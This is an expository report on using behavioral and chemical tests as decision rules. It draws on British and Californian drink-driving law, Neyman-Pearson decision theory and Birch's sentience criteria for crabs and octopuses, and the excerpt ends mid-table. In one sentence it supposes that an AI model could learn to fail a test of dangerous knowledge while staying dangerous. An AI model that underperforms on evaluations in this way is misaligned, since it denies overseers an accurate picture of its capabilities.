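# Behavioral tests as institutional decision rules

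## What it means to use a test as a decision rule

A behavioral test is a procedure that observes what an animal, a person or an AI system does and scores it against set criteria. An institution can treat the score as evidence, for instance about whether an animal feels pain. It can also use the test as a decision rule, so that a score past a certain level triggers an action whether or not anyone has settled the question about pain. Drink-driving law is a useful example, although its main test is chemical rather than behavioral, because legislatures moved from judging drivers to measuring them and explained at length why.

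### Impaired drivers and drivers over the limit

British law has separate offences for driving while impaired and for driving over a limit. Section 4 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* covers anyone who drives while unfit through drink or drugs, and a person is unfit if "his ability to drive properly is for the time being impaired". Section 5 covers anyone who drives with more than a prescribed proportion of alcohol in the breath, blood or urine. A court must therefore judge the driver's ability under section 4, but under section 5 it relies on the measurement, regardless of how well the defendant drove.

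The limit offence, the core of what lawyers call the Scandinavian model, began in Norway, according to Lockney's *A Comparison of Drinking and Driving Law in Norway and North Dakota*. The Norwegian limit was 0.05 percent by 1936 and the Swedish one 0.08 percent by 1941, as Gizmodo reports from Barron Lerner's history of the subject. (A level of 0.08 percent is 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood.) Britain had no such limit until 1967. The Minister of Transport, Barbara Castle, explained the change in a speech in February 1966, printed in Hansard's *Road Safety Bill* (1966). Courts already had to consider evidence of how much alcohol a driver had in the body, but the law gave them no guidance on how much impairment to expect at a given level. Prosecutors rarely brought a case below 150 milligrams unless there had been an accident. In London in the last quarter of 1964, a third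 of the drivers sent for trial with more than 200 milligrams were acquitted, as were nearly half of those between 150 and 200. The driver could also call his own doctor, who often disagreed with the one the police had called, as Commercial Motor recalled in 1970.

Castle proposed an offence that "depends solely upon having an excessive concentration of alcohol in the blood", and set the limit at 80 milligrams. When she reintroduced the bill that November, after a general election had interrupted it, she promised to take "the guesswork out of the law" (Hansard, *Road Safety Bill*). Her medical authorities agreed that the great majority of people are impaired above 80 milligrams. If they were right, some drivers over the limit can still drive properly, but the new offence applies to them too.

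California made the same change in two steps, which makes the logic easier to see. The Supreme Court of California describes them in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983). A 1913 statute barred any "intoxicated person" from driving. In 1969 the legislature added a presumption that a driver with 0.10 percent or more was under the influence unless the evidence suggested otherwise. That helped prosecutors, but the trial was still about the driver's condition, and a defendant with any reading could avoid conviction by raising a doubt about it. So in 1981 the legislature made it a crime to drive at 0.10 percent. Richard Burg, whose blood had measured 0.23 percent, objected that nobody can feel the difference between 0.09 and 0.10. The court thought this was probably true but upheld the law. It also quoted a Washington court's statement that "the statute does not presume, it defines" in reply to critics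 who called the new offence a disguised and irrebuttable presumption of drunkenness.

That line marks the distinction between a finding and a trigger, on which the rest of this report depends. A finding is a conclusion about whether an underlying fact holds, such as whether a driver was impaired. A trigger is a test result to which a rule attaches an action, whether or not the underlying fact is established. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes legal rules in general this way, as determinate results that follow from "triggering facts", and gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example. The 1969 presumption was still used to reach a finding, whereas under the 1981 offence the test result is a trigger.

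One way to tell a test used as a trigger from a test used as evidence is to ask which objections count. Timmie McNeal drove through two red lights and then gave breath samples that read as 0.10 percent blood alcohol. Breath machines calculate that figure from the alcohol in the breath, and in California the calculation treats 2,100 millilitres of breath as holding as much alcohol as one millilitre of blood. The real ratio varies widely between people, and within one person over time, and McNeal wanted an expert to tell the jury so. In *People v. McNeal* (2009), the Supreme Court of California held that such evidence is irrelevant to the offence of driving over the limit, because the legislature had written the 2,100 figure into the definition of the crime. But the evidence is admissible against the charge of impaired driving, where it bears on whether alcohol affected the driver. McNeal's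 lawyers had also argued that the machine was faulty, an objection that remains open under either charge, even where the test is a trigger. The jury convicted him of impaired driving but could not agree on the over-the-limit charge.

Britain later took the same approach to drugs. *Government crackdown on drink and drug driving* (2011) said ministers would examine a new offence that would remove the need for police to prove impairment case by case. Limits for specified drugs took effect in England and Wales in 2015. Convictions rose from 4,924 in 2016 to 19,709 in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalities for motoring offences* (2026). The rise is consistent with the law being easier to enforce, but it is not evidence that the people convicted were unfit to drive, which the offence does not require.

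### The parts of the rule

Any rule of this kind has the same six parts. In the bill that Castle presented in 1966 they were as follows.

| Part | In the British limit offence |
|---|---|
| Underlying fact | Whether the driver is unfit to drive |
| Test | Laboratory analysis of blood or urine, after a breath test at the roadside |
| Threshold | 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood |
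| Attached action | Conviction, with the same periods of disqualification as for impaired driving |
| Default (no result, or an unclear one) | No conviction over the limit; but refusing a specimen without good reason brings the same penalty as exceeding it |
| Who runs the test | Police at the roadside, a doctor to take the blood, a laboratory to measure it |

The default, here what happens to a driver who refuses the test, is easy to overlook. Castle attached the full penalty to refusal because, she told the Commons, a guilty driver could otherwise escape conviction by declining to give a specimen. Without that clause, the drivers who had drunk the most would have had the strongest reason to refuse, and the threshold would have caught mainly those who cooperated.

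The threshold is the most political part of the rule, although it looks like the scientific part. Castle reported that the risk of an accident starts to climb at about 40 milligrams, doubles by 80 and is twenty times as great at 160. A later review cited by the Department for Transport looked at deaths and found that the risk was at least three times a sober driver's between 20 and 50 milligrams, at least six times between 50 and 80, and eleven times between 80 and 100. In both sets of figures, risk rises with the amount of alcohol and does not jump at 80. Legislators chose that limit and can change it. Scotland lowered its limit to 50 in 2014, while England and Wales stayed at 80. Sun (2026), in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*, reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry proposed in July 2026 to lower the limit from 80 to 30. Castle had expected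 such changes and took a power to vary the limit by order, since some people already thought it too high and others too low.

### How such a rule goes wrong

An institution that acts on a test result can make two kinds of error. It can fail to act when the underlying fact holds (a miss), or act when it does not (a false alarm). How often each occurs depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects), its specificity (the share of other cases it correctly clears), and the base rate (the share of true cases among those tested).

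The share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the people tested are unfit, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose police test 100 drivers, 10 of whom are unfit, with a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The test catches 9 of the unfit drivers but also flags 9 of the 90 fit ones, so only half of the 18 positives are correct. If the police stop a different group of 100 drivers, 50 of whom are unfit, the same test catches 45 unfit drivers and flags 5 fit ones, so 90 percent of the positives are correct.

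Castle made this kind of choice when she raised the base rate of offenders among the drivers tested. Her first bill let the police stop anyone at random. The second limited breath tests to drivers whom the police suspected of drinking or of a moving traffic offence, and to those involved in accidents. She made the change mainly because of public hostility, but she also conceded that random testing might waste scarce officers on innocent people, and said the new arrangement would reach a group "more likely to include offenders".

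Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower limit, for example, catches more unfit drivers but also more fit ones. The right threshold depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Somebody has to choose that ratio, even if nobody writes it down. Sometimes the choice is built into the equipment. According to the Supreme Court of California, Robert Borkenstein, who invented the breathalyzer, explained that researchers had converted breath alcohol to blood alcohol using a ratio of 2,100 instead of a more accurate 2,300 because "they wanted to err on the low side". The machine therefore reads slightly low for most people, which lets some drivers over the limit go free so that very few under it are convicted.

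Even a perfectly accurate machine would misclassify some drivers, because blood alcohol is only a proxy for unfitness to drive. Every general rule relies on a feature that usually accompanies what its makers care about. The rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases it should not, such as a practised drinker who drives safely at 85 milligrams, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover, such as a novice who is dangerous at 60. In a review of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew gives the example of a drinking age of 21, which is under-inclusive because some people over 21 cannot use alcohol responsibly. Schauer holds that such gaps do not make a rule defective but do raise the question of whether to keep or revise it when a counterexample turns up.

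British legislators dealt with only one of the limit's two kinds of error. A prosecutor can still use the impairment offence against a dangerous novice who is below the limit, but a safe driver at 85 milligrams has no matching defence. In May 1968 a member of Parliament proposed part of one, in a bill that would have let magistrates spare a driver from disqualification if he satisfied them that he had been fit to drive (Hansard 1968). The bill would have reopened the argument about fitness that the 1967 law was meant to close, and the number would have become one piece of evidence among several. If a rule allows an exception for every mistaken case, the test result no longer triggers the decision, and someone must again make a finding in each case.

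That firmness has drawbacks. In *The Drink- and Drug-Driving Offences and the Criminal Law Paradigm*, Callow (2014) concludes that the British offences breach four principles of criminal law, including the presumption of innocence, and that most drivers do not understand what the limit means. She still thinks legal theory must accommodate the offences, perhaps because of the lives they have saved.

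### Three harder cases

Researchers could compare the alcohol test with an outside measure, the number of crashes. Road traffic law also contains a behavioral test in the strict sense, in which a constable watches a driver perform set tasks and notes the driver's physical state. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires ministers to aim for a test that indicates whether the person is unfit, so the result serves as evidence toward a finding. Attaching an action directly to a behavioral score is a bolder step, especially where there is no outside measure like crash counts.

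Animal sentience is such a case. A crab that pulls away from a hot surface may be in pain or may be showing a reflex, and it cannot tell anyone which. Scientists therefore look for markers, observable traits they take as evidence of sentience, such as an animal tending its own wound. They have no agreed theory of consciousness that specifies how many markers are enough. Cooks continue to boil live crabs in the meantime, so a government that waits for such a theory is choosing to allow the practice.

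AI companies want to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Testing this directly would be irresponsible, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and infer from the results whether the model could help. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Some companies have adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their safety policies call for stronger safeguards. A company that postpones judging whether a model has reached a threshold must still decide whether to release it in the meantime.

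Doctors face this problem when they assess mental capacity. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably save her life, and her doctors may doubt that she is able to make the decision. A functional test of capacity assesses whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. No blood test can confirm the result, and her reasons may seem strange even if she has capacity. Operating would overrule her, but postponing the decision would leave her untreated, just as accepting her refusal would.

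### Four positions

There are four competing views on what to do in such cases. The first is that an institution may let a test result trigger a fixed action while openly admitting that the result does not establish the fact. The second is that nobody should act on a test until someone has shown that it tracks the fact. The third is that the standard should vary with the stakes, requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The fourth is that institutions should drop the test and act on a fixed category, such as species or age, which is easier to apply and harder to dispute.

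People disagree partly about whether the test is informative at all. A result that is equally common whether or not the fact being tested for holds gives no reason to act, however carefully the rule is drafted. People also disagree about who should decide how serious each kind of error is. Parliament set the alcohol limit in public and its members can be voted out over it, whereas a company that tests its own model weighs its own interests against other people's.

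Finally, they disagree about whether the rule still works once people know it. In February 1966 Castle told the Commons that it could take six pints of beer to reach the limit. By November she had withdrawn the figure and refused to give another, because she feared people would drink up to it. She also warned that some drivers exaggerated or feigned injuries after an accident, hoping to avoid the police by being in hospital, and she amended the bill to allow breath tests there. Knowledge of the rule is less of a problem with alcohol, because the simplest way to pass the test is to drink less, which makes a driver safer. An AI model that learns to fail a test of dangerous knowledge, however, may be just as dangerous as before.

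## The case for acting on a threshold before the fact is known

In the 1930s two statisticians worked out a method for acting on a test result without knowing the fact behind it. Statisticians argued for decades about what the method achieved, but both sides agreed that it suited a manufacturer inspecting goods for sale. The argument for letting a test trigger an action rests largely on the claim that a government or company facing an unsettled fact is in the same position as that manufacturer.

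### Rules of behavior

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, start from a disagreement between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel. Stars that look close together in the sky may form a physical group, or they may be enormous distances apart and only appear close by chance. Bertrand calculated how improbable the closeness would be if chance alone explained it, but doubted that such a calculation could ever give a reliable answer. Borel thought it could, provided the investigator measured a suitably striking feature.

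Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson held that the two men were answering different questions. They agreed with Bertrand that no test built on probability can by itself give valuable evidence about one particular group of stars, but they thought an investigator could also look for a rule that would not be wrong too often when followed across many questions. Their example is to calculate a number from the observations, reject the hypothesis H if the number exceeds a fixed cut-off, and accept H otherwise. Such a rule, they wrote, "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case H is true". But a mathematician can often prove that anyone who follows it will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and will still reject false ones often enough.

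Someone who follows the rule can make two kinds of error, rejecting a true hypothesis or accepting a false one. Neyman and Pearson's method is to limit the probability of the more serious error, then choose the test within that limit that has the lowest probability of the other error.

Mathematics cannot determine which error is more serious. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, gives the example of a food additive that may cause cancer. The manufacturer may most want to avoid condemning a harmless product (a false alarm), while a customer most wants to avoid clearing a dangerous one (a miss). He and Pearson had made the same point in 1933 with Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They said the answer depends on factors such as whether the punishment is death or a fine and how dangerous released criminals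 are.

Neyman later called this way of thinking "inductive behavior" to distinguish it from inductive reasoning. Neyman (1957) argues in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* that a piece of research ends in an act of will, a decision to behave in a certain way from then on, which nobody can deduce from the data. He adds that people sometimes act against their beliefs. When he flew on a pleasure trip, he was convinced the plane would not crash but bought accident insurance anyway because of what a crash would mean.

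The same article criticises using one cut-off for every problem. An investigator who allows only a 1 percent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis may miss a badly wrong one more than half the time. Allowing a 2 or 5 percent chance might raise the detection rate to 80 percent. Neyman thought the trade-off could be worthwhile, depending on how much each error matters.

### Fisher's objection and the reply to it

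Ronald Fisher, whose significance tests many scientists used, thought that Neyman had misunderstood what scientists do. In a 1955 article, he complained of attempts to treat scientific tests as acceptance procedures (summary reprinted in Error Statistics, *R.A. Fisher*, 2019).

An acceptance procedure is a rule for deciding whether to let goods through. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, describes a lamp manufacturer who must decide whether to sell a batch after testing a sample from it. A batch is definitely good if 4 percent or fewer of its lamps are defective, and definitely bad if 10 percent or more are. One such procedure is to sell the batch if a random sample of 25 lamps contains fewer than three defective ones. He will then withhold about 8 percent of the batches that are exactly 4 percent defective and sell about 54 percent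 of those that are exactly 10 percent defective. If he instead requires fewer than two defective lamps in the sample, he will sell only 27 percent of the batches that are 10 percent defective, but he will withhold 26 percent of those that are 4 percent defective.

According to *Fisher, Neyman and Pearson Controversy*, Fisher considered such rules appropriate and valuable for quality control but illegitimate in exploratory science. Inspectors already called the two errors the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. *Quality improvement an expanding domain for the application of the scientific method* recounts that Fisher denied these risks could be the basis for a theory of scientific inference.

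Fisher had a point about science. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, observes that an accept-or-reject rule treats a result just past the cut-off exactly like one far beyond it, although the second seems to indicate a larger departure from the hypothesis. A scientist wants to know about that difference, but a manufacturer can ignore it because he will withhold the batch in either case. Pearson partly agreed with Fisher. Mayo shows that he regarded a test in scientific work as a means of learning, and he recalled that some of his early ideas had come to him while he was looking over an experimental plot of blackcurrants.

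A defender of triggers can concede all of this, because a minister deciding whether cooks may boil live crabs is in the lamp manufacturer's position, not the scientist's. She must permit the practice or forbid it, and waiting means permitting it. Birnbaum distinguishes a scientist, who *decides that* a hypothesis is true or well supported, from a manufacturer, who *decides to* sell a batch. A trigger leads to the second kind of decision. Even philosophers who reject Neyman's account of science tend to accept his procedures for this purpose. *Behavioristic, Evidentialist, and Learning Models* (Mayo 1985) quotes one such critic, James Fetzer, who grants that they may be "perfectly suitable for decision-making".

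The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The manufacturer can test every lamp in a few batches and find out how often his rule goes wrong, but nobody can check directly whether a crab felt pain. He also inspects thousands of batches, while the minister may decide about crabs only once.

### Decisions that come only once

*The Nature of Probability* (Fisher, 1958) illustrates the difficulty of applying long-run probabilities to single decisions with a gambler who has staked a large sum on throwing an ace. A mathematician tells him that the probability is one-sixth, meaning that the share of aces approaches one-sixth as the number of throws tends to infinity. The gambler learns "nothing whatever about his particular throw" from this definition. A company deciding whether to release a particular AI model could make the same complaint about a guarantee that it will seldom be wrong in the long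 run.

Neyman answered that a long run need not repeat the same decision. He imagined a sequence of decisions from fields such as astronomy, highway traffic and radiation biology, each with its own hypothesis and its own limit on the probability of the more serious error. Over the sequence, the frequency of that error will be close to the average of the limits. A government that kept to a 5 percent limit in decisions about crabs this year, a food additive next year and a new medical device the year after would therefore, in the long run, make the serious error in about 5 percent of the cases where it was possible.

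This is a good answer for a government that makes many separate decisions of similar weight. It works less well if the decisions all share a flaw, for example if officials judge every species by a trait that has nothing to do with pain, because the errors then occur together and do not average out. It also does little for an institution that could not survive one of the errors, however low the average. If each decision has a 5 percent chance of error, ten independent decisions have about a 40 percent chance of at least one.

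A defender of triggers therefore needs an argument that applies to a single decision, so she must put a probability on the fact itself, which Neyman avoided doing. Fisher's lecture explains when this makes sense. The gambler may use one-sixth as the probability of an ace on his own throw if the throw belongs to a set known to contain one-sixth aces and he cannot identify a smaller set, also containing his throw, with a different share. Throws made on a Friday are a smaller set, but their share of aces is the same. If a friend with foresight nudged him before some throws, and a third of those were aces, the right probability after a nudge would be a third.

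By the same reasoning, an institution may apply the rate found in past cases to a particular case until it learns something that sets that case apart. Where it has no suitable set of past cases, as with a new kind of AI model, it has to estimate the probability by judgment.

Once an institution has a probability to work with, the argument no longer depends on the decision being repeated. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if weighing the outcomes by their probabilities, even if the choice never comes up again. Birnbaum objected when statisticians used this theory to criticise standard methods of reporting scientific evidence, because the theory is about actions, but his objection doesn't apply when an institution is choosing an action.

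### The action probability

Assigning a loss to each wrong judgment makes it possible to calculate how probable a fact must be before acting on it has a lower expected loss than not acting. Neyman, in his 1956 reply to Fisher, credited the idea of assigning such losses to Laplace and, after him, to Gauss.

Let p be the probability that the underlying fact holds. If the institution acts, it goes wrong only when the fact does not hold, which has a probability of 1 − p. If it does not act, it goes wrong only when the fact does hold. So:

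Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Expected cost of not acting = p × C(miss)

Acting is cheaper when p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × [C(false alarm) + C(miss)] > C(false alarm), and therefore:

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

The right-hand side is the action probability. Dividing its top and bottom by C(false alarm) gives 1 / (1 + r), where r is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, so the action probability depends only on r. If the two errors are equally bad, the action probability is one-half, and the institution should act on whatever is more likely than not. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the action probability is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent.

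Each cost in the formula is how much worse the outcome of the wrong choice is than that of the right one in the same circumstances. The cost of a miss is therefore only the harm that acting would have prevented. If crabs feel pain but the proposed method of stunning them hardly reduces it, the cost of failing to require it is small, however much the crabs suffer.

At a cost ratio of 20, an institution should act even when it thinks the fact is only 10 percent likely to hold. Acting on a possibility does not require believing it. Neyman could buy insurance for a flight without thinking his plane would crash.

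### A worked example

An institution with a test rarely knows p, the probability that a given case has the property it cares about. It sees a score and must decide how high the score should be before it acts. Suppose it faces 1,000 cases, 100 of which have the property, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A strict cut-off catches 60 percent of the cases with the property and clears 95 percent of those without it. A lenient one catches 95 percent and clears 70 percent. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the strict cut-off produces 40 misses and 45 false alarms, for a total of 845 units, while the lenient one produces 5 misses and 270 false alarms, for a total of 370.

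| Policy | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 40 | 45 | 85 | 40 × 20 + 45 = 845 |
| Lenient cut-off | 5 | 270 | 275 | 5 × 20 + 270 = 370 |
| Always act | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |

The lenient cut-off makes more than three times as many errors as the strict one, but its total loss is less than half as large. Only 95 of the 365 cases it flags have the property, or 26 percent, so it is a poor way to find out which cases have the property. But 26 percent is far above the action probability of 4.8 percent, so acting on all 365 is right. Of the 635 cases it clears, 5 have the property, or 0.8 percent, so leaving all 635 alone is also right. Never acting makes only 100 errors, fewer than the lenient cut-off, but has the largest total loss of any policy.

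The result depends on the 260 cases that only the lenient cut-off flags, of which 35 have the property and 225 do not. Switching to the lenient cut-off therefore avoids 35 misses but adds 225 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 225/35, or about 6.4, times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, the strict cut-off is better. For example, if the two errors are equally bad, the strict cut-off is better because it leads to 85 errors, compared with 275 for the lenient one.

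Similar sums show when the test is not worth using. If a miss is more than 126 times as bad as a false alarm, the institution should act in every case, because even the five misses under the lenient cut-off would do too much harm. It should never act if a miss is less than three-quarters as bad.

Which cut-off is better also depends on how common the property is. In a companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) asked what one can say about a test whatever the prior probabilities. One can state the shares of cases that each cut-off catches and clears, but not which cut-off to choose. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases had the property, and errors were weighted 20 to 1, the weighted total of errors would be about 130 for the strict cut-off and about 307 for the lenient one. At that weighting, the lenient cut-off is better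 only if more than about 3.4 percent of cases have the property, so an institution with no idea how common the property is can't tell which cut-off is better.

### Reasons that do not turn on the cost of errors

The example assumes that the institution will follow its chosen cut-off. The institution could instead treat the score as a guide and let officials judge each case. Two legal scholars have given reasons for preferring the fixed rule, and a philosopher has explained how an institution can follow it honestly.

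Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules and standards differ in when officials decide what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because officials set it before anyone acts, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards, case by case, what was reasonable. A rule takes more work to draw up, but less work for people to learn and for courts to apply. Suppose that experts need 3,000 hours to settle on a test and a threshold, and that each case then takes one hour instead of four. The rule saves time once there are more than 1,000 cases.

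This reasoning fits drink-driving very well, because courts hear so many similar cases, but it does not fit rare decisions. By Kaplow's reasoning, a government that expects to consider three dissimilar species in a decade would do better to judge each on its merits, unless the people affected would gain a lot from knowing the rule in advance.

In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer calls a rule entrenched when it gives people a reason to act even in cases where it does not serve its purpose. Entrenchment keeps people from making an exception in every such case. Following an entrenched rule will sometimes lead to bad results, which Schauer accepts partly because officials who are free to depart from a rule will also depart from it where it was right.

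The 1,000 cases show how large that risk can be. Suppose an official reviews the 365 cases flagged under the lenient cut-off, clears 100 as false alarms, and is right about 90. He has removed 90 false alarms and created 10 misses. Since a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm rises from 370 to 480. His exceptions do good only if he is right more than 20 times out of 21. Some officials may be that accurate, but the institution would need evidence before relying on them.

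For Schauer, rules also allocate power. An entrenched threshold moves the decision from the official who handles the case to whoever set the threshold. This is a safeguard when the official has an interest in the outcome, as a company has in its own product, but only if someone else set the threshold or the company set it before knowing the result. Neyman reports that Borel similarly insisted that scientists choose the criterion for a test before examining the observations. Schauer would still let a strong enough reason override a rule in an extreme case.

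An institution can protect crabs as if they felt pain without pretending to know that they do. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it. Believing a proposition means being disposed to feel that it is true, which people cannot do at will. People can, however, choose to accept a proposition, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context. A lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. A ministry can likewise accept that crabs feel pain when it writes rules for slaughter, while saying openly that it does not know whether they do.

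In Neyman's usage, quoted by Mayo, to accept a hypothesis "means only to decide to take action A rather than action B". Someone who accepts a premise in Cohen's sense also accepts what follows from it within the same context. If the ministry accepts for the purposes of slaughter that crabs feel pain, it can hardly ignore their pain when it compares two methods of killing them. A trigger needs only Neyman's version, which commits the institution to a single action. Cohen's version is useful when one test result has to guide several related decisions, but people may come to treat the premise as something the institution has found to be true.

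### When the argument holds

The case for acting on a threshold before the fact is known holds only if the decision cannot wait, the test is informative, someone can roughly compare the harms of each possible mistake, and the action is proportionate to the evidence.

Scientists can often wait for better evidence. Neyman and his colleagues spent seven years studying how galaxies are distributed in space, abandoned their first model because it did not match the photographs, and decided they needed a new programme of observations. Little depended on the delay. An institution that can also get better evidence soon and at little expense should usually do so before it acts, and it can sometimes use an inexpensive test to decide which cases need a better one. In the worked example, the errors under the lenient cut-off together do as much harm as 370 false alarms, so even a perfect test could prevent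 no more than that, or 0.37 of a false alarm per case. If waiting for certainty would do more harm than this per case, the institution should act on the test it has.

Whether a test is informative depends partly on its error rates. Birnbaum calls the results of a test worthless if it wrongly rejects each of two hypotheses half the time, since tossing a coin would do as well.

A test is worth running only if some result would change what the institution should do, so even an informative test may be too weak to use. Suppose that the strict cut-off in the example still caught 60 percent of the cases with the property but cleared only 80 percent of the others. The test would be informative, because it would flag cases with the property three times as often as cases without it. But it would produce 40 misses and 180 false alarms, at a cost of 980, whereas acting in every case costs 900. About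 5.3 percent of the cases it cleared would have the property, which is still above the action probability, so the institution should act whatever the result.

The estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can be rough. In the example, the lenient cut-off is the best policy if a miss is anywhere between 6.4 and 126 times as bad, so people who put the figure at 10 and people who put it at 100 can agree on the rule even though they disagree about the value of what it protects. Knowing only that a miss is worse is not enough, however, because the strict cut-off would be better if a miss were 3 times as bad. Where people disagree about which error is worse, as Neyman's manufacturer and customer do, no calculation will settle it, and someone with the authority to choose between them has to decide.

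A more burdensome response calls for a higher threshold because it makes each false alarm worse. If the institution's response were five times as burdensome but prevented no more harm, a miss would be 4 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times, and the strict cut-off would become the better rule, with a total loss of 205 against 290.

Some actions also need more justification than a reduction in overall harm. A court that convicted everyone flagged under the lenient cut-off would be wrong about almost three in four of them, and most people would call that unjust even if it did less harm in total. The alcohol limit can justify a conviction partly because, on the medical advice Castle had, most drivers above it are impaired. Much weaker evidence can justify a duty to stun crabs before cooking them, because it involves no blame and is only a small burden on cooks if crabs turn out to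 feel nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch applies this kind of reasoning to sentience in his precautionary rules for animals, which likewise call for protections in proportion to the risk.

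## Sentience criteria in animal welfare law

Animal welfare law protects only some animals. Few people dispute the case for protecting mammals and birds, but the case for crabs, octopuses and insects is less clear. Birch's rules for such animals are an unusually explicit attempt to let a test result decide what the law should do without settling whether the animal is sentient. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain.

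### A rule of evidence and a rule of action

Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, starts from a principle that the United Nations adopted in 1992 for environmental policy. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Birch applies it to threats of serious harm to animal welfare. Critics complain that precautionary principles are too vague to follow, so he adds two rules that an official could apply.

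Jonathan Birch proposes two rules for drafting animal protection law. The first, BAR, sets an evidential bar. It tells lawmakers to treat the evidence that an order of animals is sentient as sufficient once experiments of normal scientific quality have found a statistically significant result showing one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of the order. (An order is a fairly broad group in biological classification. Octopuses, with about 300 species, form one.) The second, ACT, tells lawmakers to aim to include in protective law every animal for which the evidence meets that standard.

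A credible indicator is a marker that experimenters can detect and that sentience would plausibly explain. Birch's examples include learning to self-administer painkillers, avoiding places where the animal was hurt, and weighing the avoidance of a harmful stimulus against other things the animal wants. He leaves it to researchers to maintain and revise an agreed list.

Because the rules are separate, people can dispute one without disputing the other. A fisherman might accept BAR but reject ACT because he thinks protection costs too much. A zoologist can agree that crabs pass BAR and still doubt that they feel pain, since BAR only sets what counts as enough evidence for drafting law.

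BAR keeps the usual standards for experiments but lets lawmakers infer sentience from a single indicator and extend the inference from one species to its whole order. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, a reply to commentators, Birch (2017) also excludes anecdotes, even from reliable observers. He argues that welfare scientists and industry representatives already distrust each other's judgment, so they need a standard of evidence that both can check.

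Once the evidence passes BAR, Birch wants officials to ask only which measures would protect the animals most cost-effectively, not whether protecting them is worth it compared with the government's other goals. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that this is a shortcut for an expected-cost calculation in which a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Birch is sympathetic, but he prefers to avoid the calculation because nobody has a common unit for a crab's suffering and a food producer's costs, and an argument about units could delay action indefinitely.

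Another commentator, Colin Klein, objected that precaution could justify research on crabs as well as protection for them, because crabs might suffer in laboratories but the research might help to cure cancer. Birch replied that ACT does not ban the research but only brings crabs within the scope of animal welfare law, which can then regulate their treatment lightly or heavily. This is a good answer, but it means that the low bar is plausible largely because the law has to do so little for the animals that pass it.

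### One indicator or two

Several commentators thought one indicator was too few, and research on crabs gives them some support. In 2005 an expert panel advised the European Union to extend its law on laboratory animals to decapod crustaceans, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The panel relied mainly on experiments in which morphine reduced crabs' defensive reactions. In 2011 Stuart Barr and Robert Elwood gave morphine to a different species of crab, and it seemed to leave the animals limp, so the drug may have impaired their movement rather than relieved pain. By then the EU had left decapods out of its 2010 directive, after fierce resistance from biomedical researchers.

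Birch kept the single indicator but amended ACT. If an order has only one indicator, or if scientists dispute the evidence, a government may fund urgent research first and review the case soon afterwards. If the research finds nothing significant, the government should by default presume in favour of protection. Without this default, it could commission one study after another and never act.

### Why orders, and why not every animal

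Birch chose the taxonomic order as his unit because testing every species would take too long. There are about 15,000 species of decapod, and researchers have looked for signs of sentience in only a handful. A class would be too broad, since crabs and krill belong to the same class and a finding about crabs is weak evidence about krill. Birch admits that some species in an order may be sentient when others are not. Commentators pointed out that modern taxonomists regard orders as artificial groupings. He replied that lawmakers need a category that is broad and easy to understand, even if taxonomists have little use for it.

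Birch also considers presuming that all animals are sentient until someone shows otherwise, an approach the philosopher Kristin Andrews has since defended. He rejects it because it is hard to see how anyone could prove that an animal is not sentient, so research would hardly affect the law. The presumption would also cover nematode worms and fruit flies, creating large obstacles for biomedical research. He doubts that it would achieve much in any case. EU governments agreed in the Lisbon Treaty that "animals are sentient beings", apparently without exception, but they still decide case by case which animals each law covers.

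### Eight criteria

In 2020 the British environment department, Defra, commissioned a team at the London School of Economics to review the evidence of sentience in decapods and in cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), Birch, Burn and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies and assessed the animals against eight criteria, the first four neurobiological and the rest behavioral.

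| Criterion | What the animal must have or do |
|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from different senses |
| 3. Connections | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions |
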